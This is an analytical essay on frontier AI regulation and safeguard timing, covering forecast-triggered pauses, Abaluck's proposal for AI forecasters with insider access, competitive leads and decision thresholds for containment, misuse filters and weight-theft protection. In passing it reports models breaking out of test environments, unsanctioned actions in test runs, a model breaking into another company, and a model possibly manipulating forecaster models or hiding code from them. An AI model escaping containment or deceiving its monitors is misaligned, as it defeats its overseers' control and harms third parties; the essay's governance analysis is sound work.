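California's SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models with over $10^{26}$ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose its thresholds. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly the cost of two idle hours on the $20 billion cluster in the earlier example. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists both of these and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency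 legislation that Anthropic backed.

A company can also treat such documents as paperwork. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept its own separate policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

Incident reports have the firmest deadlines. A developer must report within 15 days in California, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadline will be 72 hours in New York, and it is 2 to 15 days under the EU code, depending on the harm. These reports come too late to gate the model involved, but they could warn other developers, whose models may be able to do the same a few months later. Those developers would have to hear about the incident, and Amodei's proposal that companies disclose serious incidents publicly would help with that.

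The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds no notice period and no power to block a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### What makes a forecast binding

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could build a lasting network of hijacked computers that controlled much of the internet. The warning came from a named forecaster and included a rough date, but nobody was obliged to act on it.

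A binding forecast needs a named forecaster, a probability that triggers action, a default if nobody acts, and a way to check the result. A rule with all four might look like this, using the earlier example in which pre-training starts in month 0, tool-using RL in month 3, and containment takes five months to build.

1. By month −2, an independent panel gives the probability that the model will be able to break out of a standard test environment by month 3.
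2. If the probability is 10% or more, RL may not start until the developer's containment has passed a test.
3. If the panel misses its deadline, the developer must proceed as if the answer had been 10%.
4. In month 3, before the large RL run, testers try the breakout on a checkpoint and publish the result next to the forecast.

The panel is independent because a developer's own staff would have an incentive to give an estimate just below the 10% trigger. That trigger is the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would prevent. A two-week pause cost at most about $345 million in the earlier example, so 10% is right if a pause of that length would prevent about $3.5 billion of damage. If it would prevent $20 billion, the trigger should be 1.7%.

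The default, or what happens if the regulator does not act, matters most when the regulator is short of staff. American drug law allows some steps by default and blocks others. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An agency too overloaded to review applications would let every trial start under the first rule and block every sale under the second. According to The Decoder, Amodei has warned that AI-accelerated research could overwhelm the FDA, so an AI regulator should expect the same problem.

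The Brier score is a common way to check forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the breakout succeeds, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 70% scores 0.09.

Checking also requires access to the evidence. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research came from AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, Freedom Bunker reports. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust. Some rules would be easier to check. Larsen and Dean suggest that the computing logs in their proposal could also show whether a company had kept to a waiting period.

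The EU's computing notice has nearly all four parts. The developer makes the forecast, the trigger is a fixed computing threshold instead of a probability, the default is that the Commission can classify the model itself if the developer doesn't notify it, and computing records show whether the forecast was right. This works because computing is easy to predict. The code's estimates of dangerous capability have no trigger or default.

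### Forecasts of harm as a regulatory trigger

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) is the most developed proposal for filling those gaps. Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, wants a government agency or its contractor to run several AI models as forecasters. The models would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific harmful events, such as a biological disaster, within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the headline probability crossed a threshold, frontier development would pause while people carried out an audit. Development would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

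The forecasts are conditional on the developer carrying on as planned. Otherwise, a forecaster who expected the regulator to step in could give a low probability, and the regulator would then see no reason to step in.

Forecasts over several time horizons show roughly when a disaster would happen. Suppose the probability of a disaster is 1% within three months, 2% within six months and 9% within 12 months. Seven of the nine percentage points fall after the sixth month, so the developer probably has about six months to prepare.

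An immediate pause makes poor use of that notice. Suppose containment takes five months to build and the warning comes three months before the model could do harm. An immediate pause until containment is ready lasts five months. If the developer may instead continue until the last safe stage, it has to wait only two. The immediate pause is safer when the date is very uncertain, but it delays development longer and gives developers more reason to dispute the forecast. If safeguards take 20 months, as Anthropic's first ASL-3 set did, even 12 months' notice would leave an eight-month wait.

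Abaluck wants each forecast to be as exact as a contract on a prediction market. His example fixes these terms:

- **Condition:** OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for programmers before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.
- **Outcome:** an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people anywhere in the world.
- **Date:** by 1 June 2029.
- **Cause:** access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial factor.

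These terms are exact enough for people to settle afterwards whether the event happened, but often nobody will be able to score the forecast. If a high probability persuades OpenAI to add the safeguards, the forecast's condition is never met, and nobody can observe whether the gate was needed.

Forecasts of rare events also take too long to check. If the true risk of a disaster is 2% a year, there is a 90% chance of five years without one. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance is still 59%, so five years without a disaster would be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Abaluck would test forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, and a forecaster could predict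 that rate for the next model. Accurate forecasts of these events would be some evidence, though not strong, of skill at forecasting disasters.

Abaluck analysed results from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and found that the best AI models were about as accurate as the median participant from the public but less accurate than superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy. The models are improving; GPT-4.1 scored 0.015 better on the Brier scale than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the six rounds in which both took part. Abaluck would add forecasts from superforecasters until the models catch up. Nobody has yet shown that access to a developer's internal records gives AI forecasters an advantage, and he lists this question among the first to test.

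He also leaves the threshold open. He writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action, but that the right level below that needs separate analysis. One of his suggestions is to use the largest single risk as the headline number, which could understate the total. If there were four independent risks of 4% each, the headline number would be 4%, but the chance of at least one occurring would be 15%.

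A developer's model might persuade the forecasting models to give misleading answers, or hide code from them. Abaluck would use forecasters from several companies, keep the forecasters' identities secret and run them on sealed systems that release only probabilities and records for the regulator. He would make deliberate concealment by a company a crime, but he thinks nobody can entirely prevent concealment by the models.

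### Sharing expectations before training

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report ongoing or planned training that used more than $10^{26}$ calculations. A regulation drafted in 2024 would have required quarterly reports covering the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the regulation was final. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous abilities. The governor vetoed the final bill in September 2024.

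According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei wants risk assessments before training and internal use, with developers sharing key sensitive material with regulators or independent evaluators but not necessarily publishing it. In the earlier example, an assessment on the day pre-training starts would come two months too late for containment and three months too late for weight protection. A law would have to require the assessment earlier, perhaps when the developer finishes its small runs, even though the forecast would be rougher.

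Developers could also share their forecasts with each other. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI plans to keep publishing its log-perplexity figures. If rivals did the same before each large run, everyone could see whose next model was likely to bring surprises. But this would reveal their plans to competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A regulator who collected the forecasts and published only a summary would reduce both problems.

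### Delays compared with competitive leads

Amodei estimates that top American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. The table compares those leads with the delays in earlier sections. It treats "a few months" as three and assumes that rivals do not slow down.

| Delay | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
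|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic's postponed pre-training | 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 90-day waiting period, if the new model doubles research speed | 45 days | 49% | 25% | 12% |
| Switching to SL5 after the groundwork | 6 months | 200% | 100% | 50% |
| First ASL-3 safeguards | 20 months | 667% | 333% | 167% |

A company can absorb one short pause, but repeated pauses add up. A developer that lost six weeks on each of two models a year would use up a six-month lead in a little over two years. The slowest safeguards cause delays longer than any lead, so a company acting alone can adopt them without falling behind only if it starts work on them long before it needs them.

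The American lead over China may be smaller than Amodei says. According to Freedom Bunker, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, two months after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and scored 0.6 points lower on the Respan Index. That is only one index, and it compares released models. The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have far more capable unreleased models, which would make the American lead larger than the index suggests.

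This problem led Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause training when its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month. The new condition requires a second forecast, of how capable competitors' models are, including unreleased ones. Anthropic still postponed its next pre-training run in the autumn, which suggests that it will sometimes accept a delay without a pledge. But without a pledge, outsiders cannot hold it to a longer delay.

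OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI. If several companies have such clauses, one such release could lead all of them to loosen their requirements at once.

Two companies can both prefer a joint pause and still not pause. In the invented figures below, a company that pauses alone loses $3 billion of business to its rival. Each company's pause also saves both companies $1 billion each in expected accident damage, and a joint pause costs each of them $0.5 billion.

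| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gains $1.5 billion, B gains $1.5 billion | A loses $2 billion, B gains $4 billion |
| A continues | A gains $4 billion, B loses $2 billion | No change for either |

A and B each earn more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with nothing when they could have had $1.5 billion each. A law that makes both pause solves this. If all American companies wait, the gaps between them stay roughly the same and only their lead over foreign rivals shrinks. Freedom Bunker's complaint that a wait of 60 to 90 days is a large share of any company's lead therefore applies mainly to the lead over foreign rivals.

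### The proposals of 30 November 2026

OpenAI and Amodei both published proposals for common limits on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's first principle is a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The company wants this limit even for a perfectly aligned system, since people could still lose control of something they do not understand. Its second principle is that developers must demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds using log-perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the first threshold would depend on monitorability.

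Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit. It has no numbers, dates or enforcement. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews. The proposal leaves largely unanswered the questions The Rundown AI raised about Pachocki's earlier essay: which companies would take part, what would make them slow down and who would check.

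Amodei's five principles, which are closer to a draft law, cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one, and capability thresholds. The evaluators would work like bank supervisors, who have continuing access to banks. As Hot Air summarises the principles, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, after a defined administrative process. Under the capability threshold principle, an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, could also block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. The agency could therefore act on a forecast that a model would cross a threshold.

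Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 was more specific about whom the rules would cover. The Decoder reports that they would apply to developers that use more than $10^{25}$ calculations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. An agency could block or withdraw models. Scheduled reports work better for steady risks than for new models, because a developer could train and release a model between two reports. Amodei's later principle fixes this gap by requiring an assessment before each frontier run.

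### Objections to common limits

Critics on the right see regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. Hot Air argues that most people qualified to audit frontier developers belong to a small network with ties to Anthropic, so mandatory audits would give Anthropic influence over its rivals. It also objects to the $10^{25}$ threshold, which is about 1% of the computing in a current frontier run and might cover small companies. The revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's June framework would exclude most of these companies, but only if lawmakers kept the conditions.

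The shortage of independent auditors is a more serious problem. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the companies they examine, and that a rating and assignment system stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluators. Those rules would help, but they would not increase the number of qualified people. Amodei also allows for government evaluators, who could widen the pool if an agency paid enough to recruit them.

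Brivael Le Pogam, who also criticises the waiting period, calls the regulator a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A political appointee could block a disfavoured company's model or approve a friend's. Fixed thresholds, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal would limit this, but they would also make the gate slower, and a court might find it hard to judge a forecast about a model that does not exist. Concern about a single point of failure is also a reason to let states set stricter rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even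 if they have complied with the rules.

American law would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air notes that Chinese companies released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, and expects none of them to admit Western auditors. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei proposes slowing China with export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing and should not squander it. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei admits, and doubts that China would push the frontier far if American companies slowed down. Both views are themselves forecasts, and they matter much more for a gate that may last six months than for one that lasts 11 days. China's own AI safety framework warns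 of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, which offers some common ground.

Others see no need to slow down. President Trump dismissed the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Self-policing is faster than law, and OpenAI's pauses show that it sometimes works, but OpenAI paused only after its executives had rejected warnings and its models had attacked another company. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown, so the benefits would arrive only a little later.

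Some critics, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want much more than Amodei does. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. Such a ban needs no forecast of when a danger will arrive, but someone would still have to judge before training whether a planned model would count as superintelligent.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. The White House may be unreceptive, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal gate before 2029 would probably need Trump's consent.

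## Setting the warning time when forecasts are uncertain

Whatever the law requires, a developer has to work out for itself when its warnings must arrive. It can do this for each planned model in six steps.

1. List the hazards the model could create and a safeguard for each.
2. Give each hazard an exposure date from the project's schedule.
3. Estimate how long each safeguard takes to prepare, including the time to test it.
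4. Subtract the preparation time from the exposure date to get the last day on which a warning is still useful.
5. Find the best evidence that will exist by that day, such as a forecast at the chip order, a loss prediction from small runs or a test of a checkpoint.
6. Allow for error by repeating steps 2 to 5 with longer preparation times and earlier exposure dates.

### A schedule with fixed dates

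In this example with invented figures, a developer orders chips in month −24, starts pre-training in month 0, finishes it and starts RL with tools in month 3, and releases the model in month 7. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training is the first one worth stealing. The developer needs 2 months to prepare containment, 6 to build misuse filters and 24 to set up protection against theft by a capable state. The 6 months for filters assume that the developer can build on an older filter, since Anthropic and OpenAI took far longer to build their first ones.

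| Hazard | Safeguard | Exposure date | Preparation | Last useful date | Warning needed before pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Theft protection | Month 3 | 24 months | Month −21 | 21 months |
| Harmful actions by the model | Containment | Month 3 | 2 months | Month 1 | None |
| Public misuse | Misuse filters | Month 7 | 6 months | Month 1 | None |

Only theft protection needs a warning before pre-training starts. That warning is due at month −21, three months after the chip order and more than a year before the small runs that predict the model's loss. Only the forecast the developer makes when it orders the chips can provide it.

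The other two safeguards share a deadline in month 1, when pre-training is a third complete. If tests take two weeks, the developer has to test a mid-month checkpoint, which has had a sixth of the run's compute and no RL. Such a test may find very little, so the developer would probably rely on the predicted loss and on what the previous model could do.

If the developer first notices the misuse hazard in month 4, the filters are ready in month 10 and the release slips by three months. For a model that would add $5 billion a year to revenue, as in the earlier example, the delay costs $1.25 billion. A late warning about theft is much worse. If it arrives in month 0, protection is not ready until month 24, which is 21 months after the first valuable checkpoint. Holding the model that long makes little sense, because if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a new run could by then match it with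 about a seventh of the computing.

### Uncertain preparation times

The filters might take 10 months instead of 6. The developer would then have to start on them in month −3, so it would need three months' warning before pre-training instead of none.

Whether to plan for 10 months depends on how likely the overrun is and how bad its consequences would be. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the filters take 6 months, a 30% chance that they take 8 and a 20% chance that they take 10.

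| Months allowed | Work starts | Chance of a late release | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Month 1 | 50% | 1.4 months |
| 8 | Month −1 | 20% | 0.4 months |
| 10 | Month −3 | None | None |

Adding a month to the allowance is worthwhile if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the cost of a month's delay, exceeds the cost of starting a month earlier. If starting a month earlier costs a tenth as much as a month's delay, the developer should keep adding months until the chance of an overrun falls below 10%, and should therefore allow 10 months.

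That assumes the model will certainly need the filters. If the chance is only 30%, the extra months matter less often. There is a 15% chance that the developer needs the filters and they take more than 6 months, which is still high enough to justify allowing 8. The chance that it needs them and they take more than 8 months is 6%, too low to justify allowing 10, so the developer should start in month −1. These probabilities are guesses, and engineers tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, so a developer should check its guesses against its past overruns.

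The exposure date can move too. A rival's launch might lead the company to release in month 6 instead of month 7, and with a 10-month filter the deadline would then be month −4. A delayed release would move the deadline later, but nobody should plan on a delay.

Theft protection has much less room for error. The forecast made at the chip order comes only three months before the deadline for starting work, and that margin is gone if the work takes over an eighth longer than planned. The SL5 Task Force's target dates implied 22 to 45 months of work, which would put the deadline between month −19 and month −42. If the work takes more than 27 months, even a perfect forecast at the chip order comes too late. The developer then has to start without waiting for a forecast about this model, because some model in the coming years will probably need the protection.

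### How error grows with the horizon

A forecast made at the chip order has to look 27 months ahead, from month −24 to month 3, so projections based on the growth rates compared earlier differ more than they did over 24 months. An ability that doubles every $d$ months grows by a factor of $2^{H/d}$ in $H$ months. Over 27 months, that is about 108-fold with a 4-month doubling time and about 15-fold with a 7-month doubling time.

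| Forecast made in | Months ahead | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month −24 | 27 | 108-fold | 15-fold | 7.4 |
| Month −9 | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| Month −2 | 5 | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Month 2 | 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1 |

The ratio between the two forecasts doubles with every 9.3 months of horizon, so halving the horizon from 27 to 13.5 months reduces the ratio by more than half, from 7.4 to 2.7.

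Forecasters have disagreed this much in practice. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be 3 to 5 months, but it had only six data points for this. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or 10-fold growth a year. A 27-month forecast would predict 15-fold growth at the first rate and 210-fold at the newer one.

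The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to 15 months of progress at a 4-month doubling time and 26 months at a 7-month doubling time. Fitting a trend through many models averages out some of this error, but a forecast that starts from a developer's latest model includes all of it.

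Progress can also jump. The forum post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* estimates that the time horizon doubled 2.86 times in the two months between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, rising from 12 hours to about 87. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached 17 hours. The estimate converts scores on a general index into time horizons, and the post gives a range of doubling times from 0.7 to 1.6 months, so the actual number of doublings may be less than half the estimate. But if eight months of progress happened in two, a danger would still arrive six months early, and the filters in the example take six months to prepare.

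### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The rate of progress can itself change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though factors of 1.3 and 3 were also plausible. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

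The figure has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A developer planning a schedule should use the whole range from 1.3 to 3.

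Suppose the developer in the example forecast in month −24, assuming progress continued at the old pace, that its models would become worth a state's effort to steal in month 3. If progress speeds up on the day of the forecast, an earlier model will reach that level.

| Pace, compared with the forecast | Date the ability appears | Last useful date for a warning about theft |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | Month 3 | Month −21 |
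| 1.3 times | Month −3.2 | Month −27.2 |
| 2 times | Month −10.5 | Month −34.5 |
| 3 times | Month −15 | Month −39 |

Even at the bottom of METR's range, the deadline moves to before the chip order. The calculation assumes the building work takes a fixed 24 months, which is roughly right for walls and chips.

Faster progress shortens the notice from early-warning signs in the same way. Many developers watch for a test result that usually comes some way before a dangerous ability. A sign that used to come 12 months ahead comes 6 months ahead if progress doubles in speed, which is just enough time for the filters, and 4 months ahead if it triples, which is two months too late. The developer can restore the original warning by choosing an easier test. For six months' warning, the sign must be 1.8-fold below the dangerous level if abilities double every 7 months, and 3.3-fold below if they double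 every 3.5 months. For 24 months' warning, the gap grows from 11-fold to 116-fold, and a sign 116-fold below the dangerous level seems a weak warning.

Faster development also shortens the time between models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. At a rate of one model every month and a half, about 16 would appear during the 24 months it takes to prepare theft protection. A developer moving that fast has to run the six steps for the whole series and use the earliest exposure date.

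The pace may rise further. METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, although it was not confident of this. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Pachocki, in his OpenAI essay, expects AI to speed up alignment and monitoring work too, but probably not enough to keep up with a full acceleration in pre-training.

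Waiting periods would recover some of the lost time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's proposal into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait before each new AI model joins the research delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei hopes that pacing might add a year or two, but Gould and Bostock do not think his current proposals would. In the example, four months is enough time to prepare containment but not the filters, and it is less than a third of the 13.5 months that a doubled pace takes from the warning about theft.

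Few people forecast the acceleration well. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team had not expected much of it, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders had little chance of seeing it, because the released models alone looked like a steady trend with one jump at Mythos. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer internal models.

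### Acting on a small probability

Forecasts this rough can still settle a decision, because the developer only has to compare a probability with a trigger. The independent panel's trigger was the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would prevent. This rule comes from meteorology. Anders Ångström described the idea in 1922, and J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier set it out in *The Economic Utility of Weather Forecasts* (1955).

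Consider a fruit grower who can heat an orchard for a cost of 1 and who will lose 20 if frost strikes an unheated one. If heating always saves the crop, the grower should heat whenever the chance of frost is above $1/20$, or 5%. Safeguards do not always work, so let $C$ be the cost of preparing, $L$ the loss, $a$ the share of the loss that preparation averts and $p$ the probability of the harmful event. A developer that prepares pays $C$ and still expects to lose $p(1-a)L$. One that does not prepare expects to lose $pL$. Preparing is cheaper when

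$$C+p(1-a)L<pL,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C}{aL}$$

With a cost of 1, a loss of 20 and 80% averted, the developer should prepare when the probability exceeds $1/16$, or about 6%.

For the theft decision at the chip order, suppose the weights become worth a state's effort to steal once models are 50 times as able as they are in month −24. That happens by month 3 if the doubling time is shorter than about 4.8 months. A forecaster who cannot choose between 4 and 7 months might give a doubling time that short a one-in-four chance. For a loss to occur, somebody also has to steal the weights and use them. If the chance of that is 40% without protection, the probability of a loss is 10%. This is above 6%, so the developer should start work, even though the forecast could be off by a factor of up to seven.

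As with the half-finished run, the answer changes if the developer counts only a quarter of the damage as its own, because the threshold rises to 25% and it would not prepare. A regulator can correct this by counting all the damage. A simple average also understates the case for preparing when the loss would be very large or irreversible. A fruit grower can recover from one bad frost over later seasons, but not from one that ends the business, and the deaths of millions of people can't be undone. The threshold for such losses should therefore be lower still.

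A late warning raises the threshold, because part of the safeguard will be missing when the danger arrives. If theft protection starts a year late and averts only 40% of the loss, the probability has to exceed 12.5%. Waiting for better evidence is therefore worthwhile only until the last useful date, because the developer loses nothing by waiting until then, but each further month makes the safeguard less effective.

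The developer can also gain time by doing the cheap part of the work first. Suppose that in month −21 the probability of the loss is 4%, too low to justify the full cost of 1. The first six months of theft protection are mostly design and cost 0.2. After that, a new forecast will put the probability at 20% (a one-in-six chance) or at 0.8% (five in six). At 20%, the developer spends the other 0.8 and averts an expected loss of $0.2\times16=3.2$, for a gain of 2.4. At 0.8%, it stops. The average gain is $2.4/6=0.4$, twice the cost of the first six months, whereas committing to full preparation at 4% would lose 0.36 on average. The rule for a single decision is therefore too strict when the developer can stop partway.

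### Repeated false alarms

A threshold of 6% produces many false alarms by design. If the developer acts on ten independent warnings that each have a probability of $1/16$, there is a 52% chance that none of them comes true. In that case the developer will have spent 10 units, and staff will remember ten false alarms. The spending was still reasonable, because the same policy averts a loss of 16 units each time a warning comes true.

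People can lose patience with false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Unlike households, developers can write down their response in advance, but the executives who carry it out can lose patience too. If teams tired of false alarms do the work half-heartedly, the safeguard may cost the same but avert only 40% of the loss, which doubles the sensible threshold for acting.

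Reducing the cost of responding to each alarm is usually a better way to handle false alarms than raising the threshold. A developer that acts only above 20% will ignore a warning at 15%, losing an average of 1.4 units each time ($0.15\times16-1$). Containment built for a model that turns out to be harmless still works for the next model, so the second alarm costs less than the first. Design work, spare isolated machines and staff trained to attack filters also keep their value, but retraining a model to remove an ability does not.

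A developer can also check its alarms more fairly than a weather service can. When no theft happens, the forecaster may have been wrong about the model or the safeguard may have worked. Testing the finished model for the ability distinguishes these cases. If the model has the ability, the alarm was right even if no theft happened. Publishing the probability with each alarm also helps. A company that issues warnings at 6% should expect about half of all sets of ten warnings to contain no real danger, and it should say so before the first warning.

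### How schedules fail

Late warnings can be hard to recognise, because the first sign may be an ordinary result just under a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, described it as more likely too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration,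 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

An estimate of 1.97 gives almost no information about whether the true speedup is above 2. METR's October interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies roughly a 40% chance that the speedup was above 2, if its errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If Anthropic had published such a probability, readers could have compared it with a threshold for action such as 6%.

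The developer can see sooner that a warning may come too late by tracking its slack, the time left before the last useful date to start work. If plans and estimates hold, slack shrinks by one month each month. In month −6 of the example, the developer expects filters to take 6 months and release to come in month 7, so the last useful date is month 1 and slack is 7 months. Two months later, engineers raise their estimate to 8 months and managers bring the release forward to month 6. The last useful date is now month −2, and slack has fallen by 5 months to 2. The developer should start work or postpone the release without waiting for a test to show a danger.

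Abilities that appear after a gate are a different problem, because the warning was accurate when it was given. RL adds abilities that a pre-training test cannot find, as earlier sections described. Better tools or more computing at the time of use can also add abilities to a model that has not changed. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies can spend something like 10,000 times as much on running a model as ordinary users can. A developer that tested the model on a customer's budget could underestimate what its own researchers will get from it.

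A rising score on an old checkpoint is a sign that earlier test results are out of date. Suppose that in month 3 a checkpoint breaks out of its test environment in 10% of attempts, and the threshold is 30%. In month 5 the developer tests the same checkpoint with new tools, and it succeeds in 25%. The month 3 result no longer holds, even though the checkpoint has had no further training. The current model, which has also had two more months of RL, is probably past the threshold. Repeating the test whenever the tools change takes a few days. The developer should also set its gate with a margin for the gains it expects between the test and the exposure date, which it can estimate from how much its last model gained over the same stages.

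Some safeguards are ready only on paper. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse model broke into another company in August 2026 because a "misconfiguration" let it reach the internet during cyber tests by Irregular, a security firm. Anthropic found three breaches of its own by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Checking a random sample of 1,000 runs would probably have missed them. If ten runs had involved a breach, the sample would have had a 7% chance of including at least one.

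In a schedule, an untested safeguard is marked complete with no test date, named attacker or list of findings. A safeguard that has passed only a weak attack looks much the same. The developer should therefore count preparation time until the safeguard passes an independent attack, and allow time for a failed first attempt. If containment takes six weeks to build and two weeks to attack, the total is the two months in the example. If the attackers get out, and the repair and second attack take another month, containment is ready in month 4, a month after RL was due to start.

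A company can also waive a gate even if the rest of the schedule works. Insiders might notice that someone rewrote the condition shortly before the date, that the date passed without a written decision, or that only the person responsible for the release approved an exception. These signs are easiest to see if the developer wrote the condition down early, so it is worth recording it when the developer orders the chips, before anyone has a finished model to protect, and keeping every later version.

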